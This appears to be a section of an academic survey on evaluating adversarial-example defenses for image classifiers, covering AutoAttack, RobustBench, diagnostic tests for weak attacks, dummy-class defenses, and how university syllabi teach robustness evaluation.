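Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could evaluate their defenses poorly. They thought this happened because no reliable method worked without adjustment for each new defense. They blamed many failures on PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy.

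Their own version, Auto-PGD (APGD), changes the step size during the run:

1. Start with steps of twice the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8, that is 16 levels per pixel before the projection.
2. Follow the gradient as PGD does, but carry over part of the previous step's movement.
3. Pause at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
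5. After halving, return to the best image so far and continue from there.

The large early steps search the whole perturbation budget, and the small later steps refine the best image found so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class and 8 and 3 for two wrong ones. The cross-entropy is 0.13, and its gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its logits by 100, its answers stay the same, but the gradient vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

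DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, max z_i is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, DLR is −2/7 before the multiplication and −200/700 after it, which is the same number. DLR is positive only when the model is wrong.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, which aims for any wrong answer.
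- **APGD with a targeted form of DLR**, which aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, again for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, a gradient-free black-box attack that searches at random with up to 5,000 queries.

Each white-box run takes 100 steps, and every other setting stays the same for all models and datasets. An image counts as a failure for the defense if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, which is the per-example rule from the 2019 guidelines.

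Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that make no random choices and found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one. For the exception, whose designers had run PGD with 180 restarts, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported accuracy. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. For nine evaluations of randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and left out FAB. Accuracy was again lower than reported every time, by more than 10 points in seven of the nine.

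The variety of attacks mattered because one could fail where another succeeded. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy, but 0% against the targeted DLR version. Against k-WTA, the defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two APGD attacks left 32% to 40% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. The four together left 18.50%, which showed that the 52.4% reported by the designers was much too high. AutoAttack's figure was also much too high, since the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for k-WTA left 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, but said they did not consider it the ultimate attack.

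### RobustBench

DEEPSEC, an early platform for comparing defenses, reported average accuracy over several attacks instead of the worst case. Another, RobustML, relied on volunteers, who attacked the defenses too rarely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from outsiders who attack entries with their own methods.

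They admit a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It runs no optimization loop when it classifies an image.

These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient described in 2018. Thermometer encoding would fail the first, random resizing the second and Defense-GAN the third. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test works well across such defenses, and they chose a reliable ranking over one open to every defense. They promised to relax the conditions if a reliable standard test appeared. The leaderboard is sound, but a student who learns only from its entries won't meet the defenses that BPDA and EOT were invented to attack.

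Designers must also publish a paper about their method and share the trained model, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. Designers who supply only their own AutoAttack result get a temporary entry marked "unverified".

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of some admitted models. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning based on one of the 2018 signs, a black-box attack that outperforms white-box attacks. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, the leaderboard marks the result as potentially unreliable. By 2021, only k-WTA had triggered the warning. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one then lowered k-WTA's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest known accuracy in separate columns, so readers can see when someone has found a stronger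 attack.

In 2021 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 evaluations, and the best CIFAR-10 model kept 66.56% accuracy at a budget of 8. The top entries were all variants of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, but one that omits ordinary models for comparison. The newest robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones on unmodified images, but the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), although Croce and colleagues had offered to adopt any standard attack that consistently beat it with similar compute.

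### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to check whether a failed attack was too weak to count as evidence. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. They call this the binarization test, because the altered network has only two classes:

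1. Take a test image and keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make randomly changed copies of the image, some well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its limit.
3. Run the copies through the kept layers. Train a new last layer to label the original and the inner copies 0 and the copies at the limit 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the new network, starting from the original image. Each copy at the limit is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
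5. Repeat for many images. The test score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and 0.95 is a pass.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack used steps, to see how easy the task was.

The rounding classifier shows how the test works. Its input is 0.43 and the budget is 0.05. Inner copies between 0.415 and 0.445 all round to 0.4, and a copy at the limit, 0.48, rounds to 0.5, so the new last layer can separate them by putting the boundary at 0.45. PGD still gets stuck at 0.43 and scores 0, while BPDA would pass. A hundred random points would almost certainly include a successful one. Because PGD does worse than random guessing, the designer can tell that it has failed without knowing what a better attack would be.

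Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, a set that partly overlaps with that of Tramèr and colleagues. All thirteen evaluations were weak, and the test detected the weakness in eleven. Nobody had yet published a successful attack on two of those eleven defenses. One of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04 on the test. Its evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With this fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

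The other defense, by Yang and colleagues, was a detector, which needs two versions of the test. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector can pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so an inverted version plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find them. The designers' attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

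The test's two misses had different causes. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the three-network defense from the 2020 study, the attack worked properly but received the wrong labels. It pushed each image away from the model's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. This error has no effect in the test because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly, and its prediction therefore matches the true label. In the other case, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images, which made the task too easy to reveal a weak attack.

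The difficulty is adjustable, so a designer could make the task easier until a poor attack passes. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting, easing it only until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing the score with random guessing. If the gap is small, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. Failing the test doesn't prove that the defense is weak, but it removes the reason to believe the evaluation.

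### Watching the attack run

The binarization test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look for the cause in the attack's records. They describe six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with an automatic check and a repair for each.

| Failure | Automatic check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | BPDA |
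| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 points very close to the image | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
| Lost success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the attack returned a later image that does not | Return the best image found |
| Stopped too early | The best loss still improved by 1% or more of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
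| Attack ignores part of the defense | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Rewrite the loss or the stand-in model |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for the first two failures on a few images before running the full attack, since either would make it pointless. Pintor and colleagues found the lost success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but reports failure, in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Students using that code could therefore have recorded a failure even when they ran the attack correctly and it succeeded.

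They then applied their checks to seven defenses with flawed evaluations. They also ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with each of its two losses.

| Defense | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
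| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The figures are accuracy on 100 test images. For four of the defenses, the better of the two APGD attacks did about as well as the repaired attack. The other three defenses have random choices, steps without gradients or very jagged losses. RobustBench's conditions exclude the input transformations and JPEG compression, and its warning flags k-WTA. The standard attack therefore did badly mostly on defenses where its designers had said it might, although Pintor and colleagues ran only parts of it.

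Pintor and colleagues also checked six models that had no known flaw, five of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the change, APGD still failed on two to five of ten images for each RobustBench model and on all ten for the sixth model. They called all six evaluations unreliable. This is too strong, because they did not find a lower accuracy for any of the models. An attack that fails with no limit on the change must have a fault, but the fault may not matter at a budget of 8.

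The checks also find problems more easily than they fix them. Fixing the last two failures in the first table requires writing a new loss, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that none remain.

Implementations of standard attacks may also need checking. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A student who reports "we ran APGD" may have run a much weaker attack than the one Croce and Hein published.

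### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that up to 40% of adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 defeated several kinds of adversarial training alike. They concluded that it might be too strict to train a network to give an adversarial example the same label as the original image. Their defense, DUCAT, proposed in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, therefore adds a "dummy" class for every real one, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards "dummy cat". If the network answers "dummy cat", a final step outside the network changes the answer to "cat".

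To AutoAttack, any answer other than "cat" is a success, including "dummy cat". The following made-up logits for two altered photographs of a cat show the effect, with all other classes lower:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final answer | Margin AutoAttack uses | Margin that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 6 | 3 | Cat (correct) | +4 | −3 |
| Image B | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | Dog (wrong) | +1 | +0.5 |

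AutoAttack's margin is the highest other score minus the score for "cat". To measure whether the defense is fooled, it should instead subtract the higher of the "cat" and "dummy cat" scores from the highest score of any other class. Only image B fools the defense, but AutoAttack ranks image A higher. Tramèr and colleagues warned about this kind of inconsistent loss in 2020.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote a loss that lowers both scores at once, in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*:

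loss = α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(dummy y), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_dummy)))

CE(y) is the cross-entropy for the correct class and CE(dummy y) is that for its dummy, both computed on rescaled logits. The weight α puts more emphasis on whichever class has the higher score. With c = 2, α is about 0.0003 for image A, so the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering the "dummy cat" score. For image B, α is 0.27, so the attack works to lower both scores.

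On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, a DUCAT network kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under Yu and colleagues' attack. The simplest version of their attack pushed accuracy below AutoAttack's final result within three steps. For two networks that combined DUCAT with other forms of adversarial training, accuracy was 57.18% under AutoAttack and 31.32% under their attack for one, and 50.18% and 39.83% for the other. One caption in the preprint gives 56.80% and 26.42% for what appears to be the first comparison, with no explanation of the difference, but the gap is about 30 points either way.

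These results don't show that AutoAttack's search is weak. An evaluator could give AutoAttack the defended classifier's real outputs by using the higher score of each pair as the score for that class. Yu and colleagues did not test this, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from their better attack and how much from giving AutoAttack the wrong goal. They did find that a gradual shift between the two scores worked better than an abrupt one, which suggests that correcting the scores alone might not close the whole gap.

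DUCAT seems to satisfy all three of RobustBench's conditions, since it has gradients, makes no random choices and runs no optimization loop. The leaderboard's warning would probably not appear, because all four parts of AutoAttack pursue the same goal. A carelessly applied binarization test could also miss the problem, because it replaces the last layer and so removes the dummy classes. Pintor and colleagues' fifth check should catch it, because the attack fools the network without the final step but not the complete defense, and the check measures this mismatch. However, the check requires the evaluator to treat the final step as part of the defense, and an evaluator who does so has already found the flaw.

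### A higher minimum or a new target

Supporters of a fixed strong attack say that it raises the minimum standard. If they are right, running it on older papers' defenses should expose many inflated claims, and attacks designed for particular defenses should then find little more. AutoAttack's results on the 49 models support the first prediction. Evidence for the second is mixed. The top three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2021 had best-known accuracies no more than 0.06 points below their AutoAttack results, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the lower figures came from the designers' own evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with one more standard attack. However, Yao and colleagues' automated search clearly beat AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses.

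The opposing view is that designers will tailor defenses to a fixed attack and run it instead of thinking for themselves. If so, some new defenses should do well under AutoAttack and badly under an attack built for them, as DUCAT clearly does. Croce and colleagues foresaw that designers might adapt too closely to AutoAttack, so they asked for outside attacks. Yu and colleagues write as if dummy-class defenses exploited the test on purpose. But Wang and colleagues said they chose the design because adversarial training reduces accuracy on unmodified images. That reason does not imply an intention to fool AutoAttack, and a designer who relies on one test can fit a defense to it by accident.

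There is better evidence that AutoAttack has become a substitute for thinking. Wang and colleagues called it an example of "advanced adaptive attacks", citing Tramèr and colleagues, but AutoAttack is the same for every defense, so it is not adaptive. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses AutoAttack as the safeguard against gradient masking and calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as the field's response to the 2019 checklist, because it has fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks. AutoAttack does cover those items, but the most important item on the checklist was to attack the specific defense.

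The evidence so far supports each view for a different kind of defense. AutoAttack has been a good test of ordinary adversarial training, which changes how a network learns but not what its outputs mean. It is a poor test of defenses with new mechanisms, which are what most designers hope to publish. Even ordinary adversarial training needs to be evaluated with some care. *Auto-ART* (2026), which rates the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving", cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established variant, can mask gradients under certain training settings.

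A stronger standard attack would not remove the difficulty. The method in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) searches for better combinations of attacks, but it builds them from AutoAttack's four components. Unless these components are first changed to treat "dummy cat" as "cat", they will all optimize the wrong objective.

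## What university courses assign

University courses often include "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security," the 2018 paper that attacked nine defenses, but rarely the two papers that explain how to carry out such attacks. Of thirteen public syllabi from ten institutions, dated 2018 to 2026, seven include the 2018 paper. One suggests "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses," which walks through how thirteen defenses were broken, but only to that week's presenter. None requires the 2019 guideline, "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness."

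### A seminar in the month of publication

By 9 February 2018, students in the University of Virginia's seminar *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2018) were discussing the paper that Athalye and colleagues had posted that month. David Evans, who coordinated the seminar, expected most of the students to know either machine learning or security well, but not both. Student teams published notes on the classes, and Team Gibbon (2018) wrote up this one in *Class 3*.

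The class covered four papers, starting with defensive distillation, followed by Carlini and Wagner's attack on it, the new paper, and finally the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up against attacks. Students therefore saw convincing figures for a defense before learning why they were wrong. The notes include a detailed diagnosis that covers the growth of the network's logits.

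Team Gibbon explain the three kinds of obfuscated gradient and name the attack that matches each. They also repeat the advice to state a threat model, make testable claims and evaluate against new "defense-aware" attacks. They are less reliable on how the attacks work. They write that in BPDA the attacker replaces the step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, but they leave out that the attack depends on doing this only when computing gradients.

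For EOT, the notes describe a gradient over "the expected transformation of the input". A student who took this literally would average the randomly transformed images into one image and compute its gradient, instead of averaging the gradients for each image. The notes also mix up the two parts of adversarial training. They list FGSM under the search for the worst perturbation and PGD under the adjustment of the weights, although Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the search.

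These slips matter much more to someone who wants to write the attack than to a reader who wants to know why the defenses failed. Students who summarise papers in a seminar have little chance to notice them.

### Broken defenses without the attack

Yalavarthi's (2019) *Seminar III* at the University of Hildesheim in Germany scheduled twenty student presentations between November 2019 and February 2020, each on a single paper. The January presentations were to include PixelDefend, thermometer encoding, and Guo and colleagues' input transformations. Athalye and colleagues had broken all three defenses nearly two years earlier, reducing each one's accuracy to below 10% when it was used without adversarial training. The schedule included neither their paper nor the guideline.

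The students had learned enough to question the PixelDefend paper's claims. Before Christmas they had covered ZOO and the Boundary Attack, two gradient-free attacks that Carlini and colleagues recommend as a check for gradient masking, and the paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation. But a presenter who read only the PixelDefend paper would have reported its claims unchallenged.

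Two American courses did something similar on a smaller scale. Vakanski's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) at the University of Idaho required the Defense-GAN paper for a session on generative networks. Li's *Advanced Topics in Security, Privacy and Machine Learning* (2022) at the University of Illinois listed the local-intrinsic-dimensionality detector for a session on detection, four years after attackers had reduced its accuracy to 5% or less. Neither instructor listed the paper that broke these defenses. Both also listed defensive distillation, but they had assigned Carlini and Wagner's attack on it a few weeks earlier.

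An instructor can easily mention a later attack in a lecture, so a paper's absence from the reading list is weak evidence that students never heard of the attack. It does mean that the course did not require students to read how the attack worked.

Other courses avoided the problem by assigning only defenses that have held up. In 2023, Penn State's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* assigned one reading on empirical defenses, the paper by Mądry and colleagues. A different Penn State course with the same name, taught in 2026, assigns that paper and two later ones on adversarial training. At Swarthmore College, Chaganti's seminar, which began in September 2026, assigns it with the original FGSM paper.

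Spending a single class on adversarial training is defensible, since it is the defense a student should know if there is time for only one. But students don't see a defense fail in that session. Earlier in the term, both Penn State courses assign the paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, so their students can read about one early failure. The 2026 Penn State course gives half of its grade to a research project, which should offer a "novel and sound solution" and a thorough evaluation. A student who proposes a new defense there will find neither the 2018 paper nor the 2020 walk-through on the schedule.

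### Verdict, supporting evidence or method

The seven syllabi that include the 2018 paper differ most clearly in what students are supposed to take from it. In fall 2021, students in a Columbia University course on testing and verifying neural networks were told to read "PGD attack, Obfuscated gradients not useful". Columbia's spring 2021 schedule has the same wording, which presents the paper as a verdict on a family of defenses.

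The verdict is correct, and a designer who remembers it will at least avoid relying on input rounding for security. But it doesn't help with defenses outside the family. Xiao and colleagues knew the 2018 paper when they designed k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues later broke. Someone who has learned which defenses to avoid may conclude, as Xiao and colleagues did, that the answer is a new mechanism.

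More often, instructors pair the 2018 paper with adversarial training. Chen's (2020) course *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* at National Taiwan University listed it beside the paper by Mądry and colleagues under the heading "Empirical defenses to evasion attacks". A lecture course at the German research centre CISPA in the winter of 2023 listed both papers as supplementary reading. Instructors seem to use the 2018 paper mainly as evidence that adversarial training works and most alternatives do not. That is a fair reading of its results table, although the course lists give only titles, not how instructors presented the paper.

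The 2018 paper also stayed in Chen's course as coverage of adversarial examples shrank. In 2020 Chen devoted five lectures to adversarial examples and defenses against them. By 2025 Chen had cut this to two, and most of the rest of the term went to newer subjects such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are attacks on language models (Chen, 2025, *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*). The 2025 version still included the paper, alongside Mądry and colleagues and two recent papers on adversarial training. But students choose which papers to critique, so a student could finish either version of the course without reading it.

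At Syracuse University, Fioretto (2021) assigned the paper as a main reading in *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*. It was set for a Monday session called "Defensive Distillation", although distillation is not among the nine defenses it covers. The following Wednesday, under the same heading, students read the original distillation paper, and the next week they moved on to another subject. This order, the reverse of Virginia's, puts the defense's claims last. It could work well if the class looked for the flaw in the distillation paper's evaluation. If nobody suggested that, the students' reading on defenses ended with a report that distillation worked.

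The closest thing to a method appears in a 2023 CISPA seminar, *Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose opening topic was "Adversarial Examples & Robustness Evaluation". All students had to read Mądry and colleagues and the 2018 attack paper, and those who were not presenting chose a paper to review. The reading list suggested two more papers for presenters, the 2020 walk-through and Croce and Hein's paper on AutoAttack. In order, the four papers cover a strong attack, its failures, adapting it by hand, and automating part of the work.

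Even here, the walk-through may have reached very few students. A guest presented that week, so the extra papers were suggestions for the guest. CISPA's lecture course the following winter omitted both papers.

One of the stated goals of Chaganti's seminar at Swarthmore is that students "evaluate a documented defense". For every paper, she asks them to note the threat model, the assumptions and one thing they would test, which are good habits for an evaluator. But the two papers she assigns for that week predate the 2018 attack, and neither shows a designer getting an evaluation wrong.

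### The count

In the table below, "required" means that the instructor assigned the paper to the whole class or the class discussed it. "Optional" covers suggested readings, supplementary readings, and readings meant only for presenters.

| University and instructor or course | Term | Session | 2018 attack paper | 2019 guideline | 2020 walk-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, notes by Team Gibbon | Spring 2018 | Adversarial Machine Learning | Required | Not yet published | Not yet published |
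| Hildesheim, Yalavarthi | Winter 2019/20 | Untitled, one paper per presentation | Absent | Absent | Not yet published |
| Idaho, Vakanski | Fall 2020 | Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| National Taiwan University, Chen | Fall 2020 | Empirical defenses to evasion attacks | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Syracuse, Fioretto | Spring 2021 | Defensive Distillation | Required | Not required | Not required |
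| Columbia University | Fall 2021 | Adversarial ML (2) | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Illinois, Li | Fall 2022 | Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks (Empirical) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CISPA, seminar | Summer 2023 | Adversarial Examples & Robustness Evaluation | Required | Absent | Optional |
| Penn State, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Fall 2023 | Empirical defenses against adversarial examples | Absent | Absent | Absent |
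| CISPA, lecture course | Winter 2023/24 | Black-box Attacks & Empirical Defenses | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| National Taiwan University, Chen | Fall 2025 | Adversarial Attacks & Defenses | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Penn State, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Spring 2026 | Test-time integrity (defense) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Swarthmore, Chaganti | Fall 2026 | Adversarial examples: gradient-based attacks & defenses | Absent | Absent | Absent |

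Four courses required the 2018 paper, three made it optional and six left it out. Eleven of the courses began after the 2020 walk-through appeared, and one of them suggested it.

Twelve of the thirteen courses in this sample ran after the publication of the guideline, which explains how to test a defense. None of the twelve required it: eleven did not list it, and the other, at Syracuse, also had optional readings that might have included it.

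If a quarter of all such courses assigned the guideline, the chance that eleven independent ones would all omit it is about 4%. The true share is therefore probably small, but the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. The courses are not a random sample, and three institutions appear twice. None of the guideline's nine authors, the people most likely to assign it, taught any of the courses.

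The format of the courses may explain part of the gap. In most of them, students present or criticise a research paper, and a checklist of 25 items has no experiments to present or claims to dispute. The 2018 paper has a surprising result and a table naming the defenses that failed. The walk-through should suit a seminar better than the guideline, because each chapter poses a puzzle for the reader to attempt, but its length of thirteen case studies may have put instructors off.

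Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Eight of the thirteen courses devote at least one session to certified defenses or verification, which aim to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Only the CISPA seminar has a session with evaluation in its title. An instructor can reasonably prefer proofs, because a proof also covers attacks that have not been invented yet. But proofs are still hard to obtain, and students who later design a defense without one will have to test it with attacks.

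The table also leaves out courses whose schedules list topics but no papers. For example, Shi's fall 2025 *Seminar in CS* at the University of California, Riverside, had one student-led session on attacks and another on defenses. The University of Pennsylvania's 2026 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* has a lecture on adversarial robustness and one on robust training. A 2025 ETH Zurich course covers attacks, defenses and certification, and includes a group coding project. Any of these courses might teach adaptive evaluation thoroughly.

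All thirteen syllabi are public and in English, and most are for graduate students, so they are weak evidence about undergraduate teaching or courses in other languages. Several instructors also mark their schedules as tentative. Above all, a syllabus shows only what an instructor assigned. Students may have skipped the assigned work, or may have learned the lesson from a lecture or homework problem that the schedule does not describe.

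### Textbooks, reading lists and recorded talks

These courses rely little on textbooks. Vakanski and Chaganti require none. Neither does the 2026 Penn State course, though it recommends *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville and *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* by Chen and Hsieh. CISPA's lecture course also uses *Deep Learning*, for background on neural networks. That book was published in 2016, two years before the attack on the nine defenses, so it does not cover BPDA or why those defenses failed.

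CISPA assigns three chapters of Kush Varshney's 2022 book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* for its introductory lecture. A different textbook with the same title, published in 2023, formally defines obfuscated gradients, with the three kinds from the 2018 paper. That definition helps a reader name a fault, but to test a defense, the reader also needs to know which calculation to change and how to check that the change worked.

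Some instructors begin with surveys. In fall 2023, Northeastern University's *Seminar in Computer Security* assigned two chapters of a report by NIST, the US standards agency, for a class on the types of attack. Chaganti starts with two survey papers. A survey is an efficient way to teach the vocabulary of threat models, but it has less room to follow one evaluation from the first failed attack to the one that works.

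Newcomers who aren't taking a course can use a reading list by Carlini (2018), who attacks defenses himself. He posted it on his website in July 2018 because people kept emailing him to ask how to start, and last updated it in November 2019. Its headings cover attacks, then defenses, then attacks again. He offers three versions of the list, and a separate, unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers.

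Class Central, a directory of online courses, presents recorded conference talks as short classes with their own contents lists. One is *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote by Ian Goodfellow with parts on gradient masking and on what he calls a "Pipeline of Defense Failures". He gives an overview of the research and says where he thinks it should go next.

*Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 USENIX Security talk listed on Class Central, is closer to a lesson in method. The speaker discusses adversarial training, thermometer encoding and input transformations, explores why defenses are so easily broken, and then gives "Actionable Advice". The headings in that part include "Holding Out Data", "No Bounds" and "Evaluate Against the Worst Attack". These match advice in the 2018 talks and the guideline to save a final attack for the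 finished defense, check that an attack with no limit always succeeds, and report the worst case instead of an average. An instructor who finds a checklist awkward to assign could assign this talk for the same class as the 2018 paper.

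## Exercises in which learners must break a defense

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* advises readers to plan their own attack before reading the solution, but they can skip this step. An exercise requires it, because learners receive a working defense and must produce adversarial examples that fool it.

Exercises in which learners must break a defense are unusually easy to mark, because a learner who claims success has to produce the adversarial examples. The marker checks that each image stays within the perturbation budget and that the defended model misclassifies it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare evaluating a defense to proving a theorem, and in that comparison the adversarial examples are like counterexamples that refute the theorem.

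### The self-study course

In 2020 Carlini and Kurakin, who both co-wrote the 2019 guideline, released *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness* through Google Research. In 2025 Carlini and his colleagues designed *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break defenses, and took 24 of its test cases from the course. They describe these as real defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible, and liken them to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which security students practice breaking into systems.

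The 24 cases probably contain fewer than 24 different defenses. They are numbered 0 to 23 in the benchmark's results, where cases 2 to 11 have the same accuracy without an attack, to three decimal places, as cases 13 to 22, in the same order. Ten such matches are very unlikely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the course has two versions of the same ten defenses, perhaps for two software libraries, which would leave at most 14 distinct ones.

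Simple code lets learners spend their time on why an attack fails. Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild a defense, which could take a student most of a one-week assignment. The drawback of simple code is that learners get no practice with the untidy code that researchers publish.

Learners can get some idea of that work from *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020), which shows Carlini breaking a defense that was about to appear at CCS, a computer security conference. He usually wrote a short paper after an attack but thought this "isn't very useful" for teaching, so this time he started recording his terminal before he opened the defense's code, and published the whole session of about two and a half hours. Students could attack the same defense first and then compare their approach with the recording, though its length is a poor guide to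 how long a beginner will need.

### A student study and the attack it left out

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) of Minot State University ran an evaluation that a newcomer could do in a notebook, and they described their study as "student-accessible". They trained a small network on MNIST to 98.63% accuracy and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. With a perturbation budget of 0.15 on a 0–1 scale, accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. With a budget of 0.30, it fell to 1.72% and 0.41%.

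Much of this is good practice. They attacked with full knowledge of the network, tried six budgets, reported their settings and fixed the random seeds so that others could repeat the work.

They then added a defense, bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels. It is one of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues tested in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018). Hummel and colleagues rounded the PGD images they had already made against the undefended network and classified them again. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%.

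They presented the defense only as an illustration and warned that a stronger evaluation might defeat it, but they did not attempt one. They repeated the test with five random starts, found a gain of between 14.08 and 14.60 points each time, and noted that this was far larger than the variation between runs. That shows the result is repeatable, but the attack ignored the defense in every run.

A student could finish the job as an exercise:

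1. **Run the defended network without an attack.** Hummel and colleagues give the accuracy on clean images only for the undefended network, so the cost of the rounding is unknown.
2. **Run PGD through the rounding.** The gradient is zero, the images never move from their random starts, and accuracy probably stays high. The student should recognise this as a failed attack.
3. **Switch to BPDA**, treating the derivative of the rounding as 1.
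4. **Check the step size.** If the 16 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are 0.067 apart, and a black pixel has to rise by more than 0.033 before the network sees any difference. With steps of 0.01, that takes four steps from the original image, so the first few gradients are identical. More steps or larger ones should help.
5. **Keep the worst result for each image.** With the original PGD images included alongside the BPDA ones, accuracy cannot be higher than 46.56%.
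6. **Repeat for other budgets.** With a budget of 0.5, accuracy should fall to 10% or less, since the attacker can turn every image grey.

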